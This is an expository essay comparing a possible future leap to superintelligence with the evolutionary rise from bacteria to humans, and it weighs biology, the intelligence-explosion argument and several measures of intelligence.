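# A Leap in Intelligence as Large as That from Bacteria to Humans, and Whether Its Course Can Be Chosen

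## The comparison and the argument built on it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly every task that requires thought. Some writers expect the gap between such a system and a human to be enormous, perhaps as wide as the gap between a human and a bacterium. This claim is often paired with another, that people alive now may influence what kind of intelligence comes next, and that its descendants may settle planets around other stars and eventually in other galaxies. If all of this is right, some choices made in the coming years or decades could matter for longer, and over more of the universe, than any humans have made before.

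"Intelligence" here means the ability to achieve goals across many situations. The definition is loose, but it covers people, machines and bacteria, which achieve a few goals, such as finding sugar.

### Bacteria as a yardstick

The cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, has come closest to stating the comparison explicitly. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and that humans may already be near the limit. He thinks silicon computers are free of these constraints, so their further development "could be as dramatic as the evolution from monocellular organisms to humans".

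Rees has made similar comparisons about the future of life in general. The Sun formed 4.5 billion years ago and has fuel for another six billion. In *Deep Time And The Far Future*, Rees reasons that this leaves enough time for posthuman evolution, "organic or inorganic", to bring greater qualitative changes than those between single-celled organisms and humans. In BBVA OpenMind's *Interstellar Travel and Post-Humans*, he expects any creatures that watch the Sun die to be "as different from us as we are from a bug". Another version of the sentence uses bacteria instead of a bug.

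These claims differ slightly. A great deal could change in six billion years without anybody building a computer, and two creatures can differ enormously without one being more intelligent than the other. Only the 2015 essay ties the comparison to computers, and even there Rees writes "could". He also leaves the date open. Cautious people think in centuries and others in decades, but he thinks they disagree about the speed of change, not its direction.

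Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses more on what changed between bacteria and humans. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, he sorts life into three stages by how much of itself it can redesign. He calls an organism's body its hardware. Its software is everything it uses to turn sensation into decisions, including its skills and knowledge.

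Bacteria are Life 1.0. Many of them find sugar by changing direction whenever the concentration has fallen over the last couple of seconds. No single bacterium learns this rule or can drop it. Natural selection put it into the DNA over many generations, along with the design of the sugar sensor and of the flagella, the filaments that drive the cell through the water. Humans are Life 2.0. Their bodies still evolve slowly, but they acquire most of their software after birth, by learning, and can change it at once. A girl who finds out that she has a peanut allergy, for example, starts avoiding peanuts immediately. Tegmark estimates that human DNA holds about a gigabyte of information and the connections between a person's brain cells about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times more, so nobody could be born speaking perfect English. Life 3.0 would redesign its hardware too. Tegmark allows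 fractions on this scale, so mice might rate 1.1 and today's humans, with their pacemakers and artificial knees, 2.1.

The scheme makes the two steps alike in kind, since each brings one more part of life under deliberate control, but it does not make the second as large as the first. That control is not necessarily human. Tegmark calls Life 3.0 "the master of its own destiny", meaning the destiny of the new kind of life, not of the people who built it.

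### The intelligence explosion

The worry that machines might overtake people quickly is about as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) first argued from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only a million went into the human form, so perhaps the main problem in building a mind is to reach the level of a small lizard. He thought that getting from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more money, but that getting from there to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it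 how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used evolution to show how short the last stretch up to humans might be, which is nearly the opposite of Rees's aim of showing how long the next stretch might be.

Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good made the statement that most later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did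 not say in that passage how to meet this condition.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI improving AI. As the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* points out, AI systems could surpass humans without one, gradually, in one ability after another. An explosion also requires a trigger at some particular point and very fast growth after it.

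In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that runaway machine intelligence would bring a "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth." He reasoned that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every answer in the world itself. Humans can try out answers in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as radical as the one between humans and the lower animals.

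Vinge doubted that superhuman intelligence was only a matter of speed. He called a human-like mind that ran faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a very fast dog would produce any human insight. "Strong" superhumanity, which he admitted was hard to describe, would differ from human thought in more than speed. He also thought Good had not followed his argument to its most disturbing consequence, which is that a machine of this sort would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

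The earliest predicted dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Good guessed 1978, and in a later passage that Vinge quotes, he thought such a machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Vinge's own range, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. The missed dates do not refute the mechanism, but they suggest that the comparison with evolution is a poor guide to timing.

These writers use "a leap as large as that from bacteria to humans", or something close to it, in different senses. One is an equal gain in ability, which seems to be what Rees means by the "amount and intensity" of machine thinking. Another is an equally deep change in kind, as with Tegmark's stages or Vinge's dog. A third is an equally large effect on the planet and life on it, which is the sense closest to Vinge's "rise of human life". A machine could meet one of these standards and miss the others.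 For example, an AI that thought exactly as people do, but a million times faster and in a million copies, might transform the Earth without being a new kind of mind.

### What counts as AGI and as superintelligence

The phrase "far surpass" is vague. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives definitions precise enough to argue over.

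Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a system roughly as intelligent as one person, which performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current AI systems already exceed humans in many respects and fall short in others. As an example of their strengths, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that a forced version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because its weakest abilities will be the last to reach the human level.

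Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. A program that beats every human at the board game Go does not qualify. Millions of copies of one AI working in parallel can count as a single superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the bar for superintelligence with a test. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, and no machine would ever count as beating them.

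The report also considers, but sets aside, a stricter definition of superintelligence as a system that performs no better with a large group of humans helping it than it does alone. People who use AI to amplify their own abilities might keep contributing for a long time, making the definition harder to meet. The phrase "human obsolescence" is also misleading, because someone still has to direct the system toward results that humans find worthwhile.

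The chosen bar for superintelligence is very high by everyday standards, but it is still a comparison with humans. A system could pass it comfortably and still be much closer to a human in intelligence than a human is to a bacterium. Evidence that superintelligence is near is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the larger leap.

### The argument in five premises

Rees, Vinge and the others each supply a piece of a longer argument. Its premises are these:

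1. The step from bacteria to humans was a real rise in intelligence. Tegmark takes this for granted when he calls Life 2.0 "much smarter" than Life 1.0.
2. A rise of like size above humans is possible. This is what Rees holds about silicon computers.
3. Machines could bring it about, perhaps quickly. Good's explosion is the usual ground for "quickly". The website *Intelligence Explosion* adds another: blind evolution produced the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and a designer with some foresight can search more efficiently.
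4. People can influence which kind of mind results, and the influence can last. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions", Vinge wrote, and he compared the situation to starting an avalanche. The research organisation Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describes the decisions around such an event as "forks in the road of human progress".
5. What results may spread through the universe, so the difference between one outcome and another is enormous. Rees expects a machine culture to extend far beyond Earth, and Tegmark hopes that Life 3.0 will bring a largely lifeless cosmos to life.

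The conclusion is that people alive now may be able to affect what kinds of minds exist over very long times and distances, and so have strong reason to find out how to do it well.

Some of these premises depend on each other. The claim that a rise "of like size" is possible means little without the claim about bacteria, which sets the size. If machines can bring about such a rise, then it is possible, but it could be possible even if people never manage to build machines that achieve it. The premise about influence is more independent, since people might shape the machines that succeed them even if those machines were no cleverer than their makers. Whether anything can cross the distances between galaxies is a matter of physics and engineering, and is logically independent of the claim about bacteria.

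A faster leap would also be harder to influence. Forethought warns that a fast intelligence explosion would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Vinge's essay describes both the freedom to set initial conditions and a runaway "beyond any hope of control". A slow leap would leave more time to correct mistakes, but it would also leave more decisions to later generations.

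Even if each of the five premises is likely, all five together may not be. If, for illustration, each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only one premise failed, though, part of the argument would usually still hold.

Most of the argument would stand even if there had been no real rise from bacteria to humans. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies something like such a rise on his website, The Technium. He says that bacteria alive today are "as highly evolved as humans" and that intelligence is a collection of abilities that no single scale can rank. If he is right, nobody can say how the coming leap would compare in size with the one from bacteria to humans. But machines might still outdo human experts at every task that humans care about, and people might still have a say in what those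 machines were like.

A ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level would weaken the argument more. Good considered a ceiling for machines, which would leave them "merely fantastically useful", but thought it unlikely. Even with a ceiling near the human level, AI systems of roughly human ability that were fast and easy to copy could come to outnumber people and take over most decisions, so their goals would still matter.

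The leap might also come without thinking machines, or come slowly. Rees includes genetic modification among the means, and much of Vinge's essay is about "intelligence amplification", the improvement of human minds through networks and closer links with computers. If the change took centuries, the argument would still hold, but its advice would apply mostly to people not yet born.

Losing the premise about influence would weaken the argument most, because it would leave only a forecast that nobody could act on. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, calls succession to AI "inevitable". That claim still leaves open which AIs would succeed humans. Daniel Faggella, who hosts the interview series The Trajectory, asks his guests how to define and create a "worthy successor". Influence might also be temporary. If it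 faded after a century, it would matter a good deal to whoever lived in that century but would hardly affect what later happened across the galaxies.

If nothing ever leaves the solar system, the stakes are vastly smaller. They would still include everyone on Earth and all their descendants, and most people making arguments about AI have never claimed higher stakes than that.

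## What changed between bacteria and humans

The argument's first premise is that intelligence really increased from bacteria to humans. Judging that premise requires knowing what bacteria can do and what evolution added later.

### How a bacterium finds food

Escherichia coli, or E. coli, is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. It swims by spinning its six to eight flagella. When they spin counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they spin clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up pointing in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* puts the average run at about one second and the average tumble at a tenth of a second.

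Bacteria are too small to detect a difference in food concentration between the two ends of their bodies while swimming, according to *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil*. E. coli instead compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbles less when it has risen. Runs toward food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually drifts toward the food even though it cannot aim a tumble.

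This comparison requires a memory. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* traces it to chemical changes in the cell's receptors:

1. A food molecule binds to a receptor, which changes shape and inhibits an enzyme inside the cell called CheA.
2. CheA normally activates a protein, CheY, that makes the flagella reverse. With less active CheY, the cell tumbles less.
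3. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme (CheR) attaches small tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity. When food becomes scarcer, a further enzyme (CheB) takes tags off.

The tags lag behind, so they record the recent past, while the bound food molecules reflect the present. The difference between the two determines how often the cell tumbles. If the food concentration stops changing, the tags catch up and the cell returns to its default behaviour.

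The system that bacteria use to sense chemicals and steer can respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in the share of its receptors that are occupied, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. Some models of its chemistry use as many as 158 differential equations, but *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* notes that one or two are often enough to describe the part that governs swimming.

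A memory of a few seconds suits a cell this small. Random collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so older readings would be little use for judging its present heading. The memory holds only a recent concentration, not the place where food was or a route back to it. If the cell had to cross a poor patch to reach a rich one, its rule would hinder the crossing. The circuit also cannot learn that a neutral chemical is a sign of food, and only a change in the genes could add such a rule.

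### From complex cells to central brains

*The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, dates the oldest fossil cells to about 3.5 billion years ago and the first complex cells, which have a nucleus and other internal compartments, to perhaps two billion years ago. Complex cells most likely arose when a bacterium came to live inside a host cell from another group of simple microbes, the archaea. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) calls the divide between simple and complex cells the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. He reports a growing consensus that energy explains it, because mitochondria gave a cell more available energy per gene, which let its lineage experiment with more genes.

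The merger did not directly produce much intelligence, though some single complex cells can learn in a minimal way. Stentor, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, habituates, meaning it gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus.

Many-celled bodies evolved more than twenty times, but only plants, animals and fungi developed complex ones. Animals appeared around 600 million years ago. Their cells specialise and pass on their specialities when they divide, so a skin cell produces more skin cells even though it carries the same DNA as a muscle cell. Large bodies were harder to coordinate because chemical signals spread slowly. Nejad Kourki (2025) argues in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* that animal cells first coordinated collectively, for example in sheets that contracted together, without cells dedicated to the task. Neurons, which specialise in coordination, came later.

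*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) sorts nervous systems into five basic designs by their "control flow", the paths that information takes between sensation and action.

The earliest kind of nervous system is decentralised. Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has a net of neurons and no brain. The net has three separate circuits. One makes the animal thinner, another pulls it into a ball, and the third stretches it out in response to light. Nerve nets probably arose because they coordinated bodies faster than drifting chemicals could. Cells without nerves already had most of the necessary parts, such as the channels that carry electrical signals across cell membranes.

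In a centralised system, such as a flatworm's, the main sense organs feed a brain in the head, which sends commands to the rest of the body. This takes less wiring. Connecting 100 parts directly to each other takes 4,950 links, but connecting each to a hub takes only 100. The brain can also combine the senses, so worms can learn to respond to a signal in one context and not in another. Nearly all the main animal groups appear in the fossil record by about 530 million years ago, so central brains are probably at least that old.

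Insect brains are recurrent, so their output loops back and influences earlier stages of processing. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which lets the insect connect two events separated in time. Loops also save space and energy, because the same neurons can process a signal several times, while a one-way network would need extra layers.

Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses have what Barron and colleagues call a laminated design, in which many looping subsystems work side by side on the same information. When a mammal practises a movement, for instance, control shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum, a region that refines movements. The fifth design, reflection, appears in humans. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and change it to suit a task, so it can learn better ways of working as well as better answers.

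### Learning, imagination and language

The philosopher Daniel Dennett classified creatures more simply, by how they find good behaviour. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through natural selection. "Skinnerian" creatures try things and repeat what works. "Popperian" creatures first test actions in an internal model, so they can reject a bad idea without dying from it. "Gregorian" creatures add language and learn from other minds.

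With the move from the Darwinian to the Skinnerian level, adaptation can happen within a single lifetime instead of over generations. Researchers have reported associative learning in sea anemones, which have no brain, but brains greatly extended it. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed that associative learning helped cause the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms around 530 million years ago.

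Planning by imagined trial is harder to date. It seems to have developed by degrees, though Vinge treated it as the great human advantage over other animals. Insects can predict the results of their own movements in elementary ways. The layered brains of vertebrates can predict over several timescales at once. Mammals, which appeared roughly 200 million years ago, expanded this ability as their prefrontal cortex grew.

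Most of what even a very good planner learns is lost when it dies, unless others can learn it too. Many birds and mammals learn from each other, and some groups have lasting traditions. Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, regard this as a second kind of heredity, which transmits behaviour without changing the DNA. Language made this kind of heredity far more powerful. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which only a few types can be passed on, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals who will ever live. DNA and language are both unlimited in this sense. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, and even if only one in a trillion made sense, there would still be 10¹⁸ meaningful sequences.

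With language, people can pass on instructions for situations that neither speaker nor listener has met. They can also negotiate who does what, and so carry out tasks too complex for one person. Each generation can start from what the last one knew, so culture accumulates. Szathmáry favours a scenario in which rudimentary language began with Homo erectus, a human species that appeared nearly two million years ago, as groups cooperated to drive predators off carcasses. That date is a hypothesis, since speech leaves no fossils. Jablonka and Lamb suggest that early humans at first had to learn every element of communication from each other, and that natural selection then favoured children who learned it quickly.

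### Two lists that disagree

*The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), the best-known account of the great steps in evolution, proposed that life became more complex through a series of changes in how organisms store and transmit information. The original list had eight entries: molecules enclosed in compartments, chromosomes, DNA with proteins, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms, colonies with sterile members, and human societies with language.

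Many of these transitions have features in common. Units that used to reproduce on their own can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, and they divide the labour between them. Something also limits conflict between the parts. Genes on one chromosome, for example, get copied together, so none can gain by copying itself faster than the rest. Such changes are hard to reverse. Mitochondria, for instance, can no longer live independently because most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus. But none of these features is essential, and Szathmáry stresses that he and Maynard Smith never claimed that every transition had all of them.

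Szathmáry's revised 2015 list of major evolutionary transitions has seven entries, but only three lie between bacteria and humans: complex cells, many-celled bodies and language. Two others concern the origin of the first cells, including the genetic code, which bacteria already have. The remaining two, the origin of the structures that let plants photosynthesise and the origin of colonies like those of ants, occurred outside the human lineage. The list omits everything that happened to brains in the half-billion years before language.

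Jablonka and Lamb call the nervous system's absence from the list "the big omission". They admit that they had overlooked the nervous system themselves, because they had been looking for new ways of passing information between individuals, and it moves information within one. They argue that it belongs on the list anyway, because it created a new type of individual and made social learning possible. Szathmáry's revision puts the nervous system in a side category, "filial transitions", for new evolving systems that arise within an organism, and leaves their study unfinished.

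The list by Barron and colleagues has nearly the opposite gaps:

| Addition | Approximate date | On Szathmáry's list? | On Barron and colleagues' list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 2 billion years ago | Yes | No |
| Many-celled animals | 600 million years ago | Yes | No |
| Neurons | 600 to 530 million years ago | No | Yes, as decentralised systems |
| Central brains | By 530 million years ago | No | Yes, in several designs |
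| Learning by association | Probably by 530 million years ago | No | No, though new designs extend it |
| Planning by imagined trial | Uncertain; well developed in mammals | No | No, though lamination extends it |
| Language and cumulative culture | Perhaps the last 2 million years | Yes | Only through reflection |

Learning and planning are missing from the last column because Barron and colleagues count changes in structure, not new abilities. They attribute an ability that helped an animal at once to ordinary natural selection, and evolution cannot select an ability for benefits that only distant descendants will enjoy. A new structure can avoid this problem because it may spread by doing an old job more efficiently, and only later make possible things that the old structure could not do. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection required language or the reverse.

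The list of brain designs is more relevant to the premise about intelligence because it follows what an individual can learn and do. Szathmáry's list better explains the human effect on the planet, which depends on large groups and accumulated knowledge. But language fits his list awkwardly. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the criticism that human societies, unlike complex cells, did not form by merging free-living units into a higher-level individual.

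### Was it a real rise?

One objection is that humans evolved from bacteria through a long series of unrelated steps, not a single one. Accounts also differ on the number of steps. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the original eight transitions with the biochemist Nick Lane's ten great inventions, which include sight, warm blood and death, and with the biologist Eugene Koonin's six transitions, which end at the main groups of animals and have no separate entry for humans.

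The total rise in intelligence from bacteria to humans is the same however many steps it is divided into, so disagreement about the number does not refute the premise. But the existence of several steps changes what a "comparable leap" would mean. A single new invention, even one as important as the neuron, would match only one step. Equalling the whole rise would probably take several changes, each depending on the ones before it.

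Gould raised a deeper objection, that natural selection adapts creatures to local conditions and has no tendency toward progress. Life began about as simple as it could be, beside what he called a "left wall" of minimal complexity. Any lineage that changed much could therefore only become more complex, and occasionally one did. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts how Gould compared this to a drunk staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side, who tends to end up further from the wall without trying to leave it.

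On this view, humans are a rare accident at the far end of the range, and the typical organism is still a bacterium. Gould pointed out that life stayed almost entirely single-celled for five-sixths of its history, and that one person's gut holds more E. coli cells than there have ever been people. Many lineages, such as parasites, do well by becoming simpler. Today's bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have, as Kelly also notes.

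Gould was probably right about most of this, but the premise can still be true. It requires only that some lineage became much more intelligent, not that evolution was directed toward intelligence or that most lineages became more intelligent too. Gould accepted that successively more complex creatures appeared. Szathmary and Maynard Smith agreed with him that theory gives no reason to expect complexity to rise. The more complex organisms also didn't have to displace the bacteria. Koonin (2016) notes in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* that simpler and more complex forms come to coexist after a transition.

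There is fairly strong evidence that the maximum complexity of organisms has risen. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, published in 2026, cites several measures of it that have increased over geological time, including the number of cell types. Researchers still disagree about whether selection drove the increase or random change was enough. But complexity is not intelligence, and an animal with more cell types is not necessarily better at reaching its goals. The growth in what animals can learn is better evidence that intelligence has increased. A worm can learn things that hydra apparently cannot, and a human can learn nearly anything that other humans know.

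Gould's argument is a stronger objection to a claim sometimes added to the premise, that superintelligence is the natural continuation of a trend billions of years old. If the rise was a random drift away from a wall, it has no built-in tendency to continue. Barron and colleagues, who believe in real transitions, also call the ones they describe "cumulative but not progressive". For example, a nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex brain, and a short-lived insect would gain little from a large one.

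The last objection is that the comparison underrates bacteria. E. coli has a memory and acts on it. Bacteria swap genes, so a useful trait can pass between lineages. Some species gather into many-celled structures called fruiting bodies. Researchers in basal cognition study whether bacteria, plants and slime moulds might think.

Nejad Kourki takes this work seriously but repeats a warning from other philosophers of biology. If every kind of responsiveness counts as cognition, so does most of what living things do, and the word no longer explains anything. A more useful question is what new abilities a system can acquire. A rat that learns to press a lever acquires a new rule, whereas E. coli goes back to its original rule once the tags on its receptors have adjusted.

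The objection is right that a bacterium should not be set at zero. Many comparisons are also lopsided because they match a single cell against a human with language, schooling and a civilisation to draw on. It would be fairer to compare a population of bacteria that share genes with a population of humans who share ideas. The gap would still be enormous, but much of it would come from how each population stores and spreads what it has learned, and less from the individual brain. The gap can be given a number only if a single scale can cover both.

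### What a further step would have to add

By the standard of Barron and colleagues, a further transition needs a new way of controlling the flow of information that makes new abilities possible. Greater speed or size would not be enough. A brain that ran a thousand times faster with the same organisation would be like Vinge's very fast dog. Human reflection hints at what the new kind of control might be. People can change how they approach a problem, often by talking themselves through it, but they cannot inspect or rewrite the circuits that do the thinking. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary computers can already modify their own programs, although programmers seldom use this ability. A mind that could modify itself in this way, and understood the results well enough to improve them, would go beyond anything on their list.

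By Szathmáry's standard, another major transition would require separate units to join into a larger whole, achieve together what they could not achieve alone, and pass on information in a new way. Human society is one candidate. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces the proposal that society is, or may become, a new level of life that dominates the people in it, as an organism dominates its cells. Machines that could copy a learned skill directly from one to another would also pass on information in a new way, since humans have to teach every child from the beginning.

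Such a step may be impossible to recognise when it happens. A new brain design may at first do only what the old one did, but more efficiently. Szathmáry thinks biologists could tell that a population was on its way to a transition by seeing units join together and a new form of inheritance appear. But they could tell whether the transition was major, or one of the many that never led to much, only from what the population's descendants did.

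## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Saying that a future gap in intelligence will be "as large as" the one between bacteria and humans requires measuring both gaps. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) ask which creature, perhaps a lizard or an insect, is a thousand times less intelligent than an average person. They call even the attempt to put numbers on intelligence "highly misleading". Three measures are general enough to try on a bacterium, a chess program, a human and a large company, but they give very different answers.

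### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent's policy, the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened to it so far. The agent can be a program, an animal or a person pushing buttons.
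- **μ** is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the expected reward, the total that the agent would collect in that environment on average.
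- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.
- **Υ** is the resulting score.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter regard preferring 10 as part of intelligence.

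Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that building a practical test this way is "not straightforward".

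Some systems can still be roughly ranked. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter show that a trivial program would beat it by keeping a table of which actions have brought reward. E. coli's rule for finding food, applied to any reward, would get some reward in many simple environments, so the bacterium might also outrank Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but they do not estimate a human's score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they think some learning programs might not be far behind. A well-run company should score at least as high as most of its staff, because it could give each task to the employee who was best at it.

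The score also cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so does the reward in each environment. Suppose, for illustration, that a bacterium scored 0.1 and a human 0.6. Another gain of 0.5 would then be impossible. But a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 might still mean that a huge number of new problems had been solved, since complex environments have tiny weights.

The ranking depends partly on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights given to those environments. Different weights could rank the same agents in a different order.

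### Bits per second

Information rates are easier to measure. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much information the bacterium gets per second about whether food is becoming more or less concentrated. They held cells still, changed the concentration around them and recorded the response of CheA, the enzyme that the cell's receptors control. They then combined these recordings with the tracks of swimming cells. In gentle gradients, where the concentration changes over millimetres to centimetres, E. coli takes in about 0.01 bits per second. At that rate it needs about 100 seconds to answer one yes-or-no question, although it decides whether to tumble about once a second. It copes by slightly biasing many decisions, and it climbs the gradient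 at about 66% of the highest speed possible with so little information.

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues found that in shallow gradients, the molecules reaching a cell carry about a hundred times more information than the cell uses. The cell loses most of it to noise in its own chemistry. Endres replies in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) that bacteria may not need the information they lose.

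Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate for humans at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. People who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded first memorise the cube, taking in 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. The activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. These figures count only what affects the task, so they include which key a typist presses but not how hard (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

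The human rate of 10 bits per second is therefore about 1,000 times the bacterium's 0.01. E. coli's rate rises with the square of the gradient's steepness, so the ratio runs from roughly 300 to 4,500 across the gradients in the 2021 experiments. By this measure, the creature a thousand times below a human is a bacterium, not a lizard or an insect. Zheng and Meister also calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second for a fly, which would put humans only 16 times above it, but the fly's rate covers just one dimension of its steering.

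The figures for humans and E. coli are not quite comparable, because the bacterium's measures what a sense picks up, while the human one measures what people do with what they sense. Human senses take in about a billion bits per second. Dividing that by the bacterium's 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 billion instead of 1,000. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting unconscious processes such as walking could also raise the human figure a lot.

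A worse problem is that the measure shows how fast an agent makes choices but not how good they are. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most about five bits. At three minutes a move, that is 0.03 bits per second, about the same as E. coli in a fairly steep gradient. A chess program, its human opponent and a beginner all have the same rate if they take equally long over each move.

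A company's rate depends on what counts as its behaviour. If 100,000 employees each contribute 10 bits per second, the company's rate is a million bits per second. If only the board's decisions count, and the board picks one of a thousand options each week, the rate is about 0.00002 bits per second, hundreds of times lower than the bacterium's.

A thousandfold step above humans would mean 10,000 bits per second. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Even one book of 500,000 characters every five seconds comes to 100,000 bits per second, counted the same way as the typist's 10. So in reading, at least, machines have already made a larger step than the one from bacteria to humans, though Rees presumably meant more than reading speed.

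### The cognitive light cone

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, compares minds by the reach of their goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he defines a being's cognitive light cone as the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to influence. The term comes from physics, where a point's light cone contains the events that a signal from that point could affect. A tick's cognitive light cone is tiny. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Humans remember about a century at most, plan decades ahead and sometimes try to change things on the other side of the planet.

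E. coli remembers a few seconds and swims less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time. If a human's goals span 30 years and the width of the Earth, they extend roughly 300 million times further in time and 100 billion times further in space. A second leap by the same ratios would require a mind whose goals spanned nine billion years and more than 100 light years.

Levin sees no upper limit to the cone and expects engineered minds to have larger cones than humans have, though he points out that some people already worry about the eventual death of the Sun. A person can have a very wide cone and achieve almost nothing within it, while a chess program nearly always achieves its goals, which extend no further than the board and the end of the game.

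| | Legg–Hutter score | Information rate (bits per second) | Cognitive light cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli | Unknown, probably low | About 0.01 | Seconds; under 0.1 mm |
| Chess program | Very low | About 0.03 at three minutes a move | One game; one board |
| Human | Unknown | About 10 | Decades; sometimes the whole planet |
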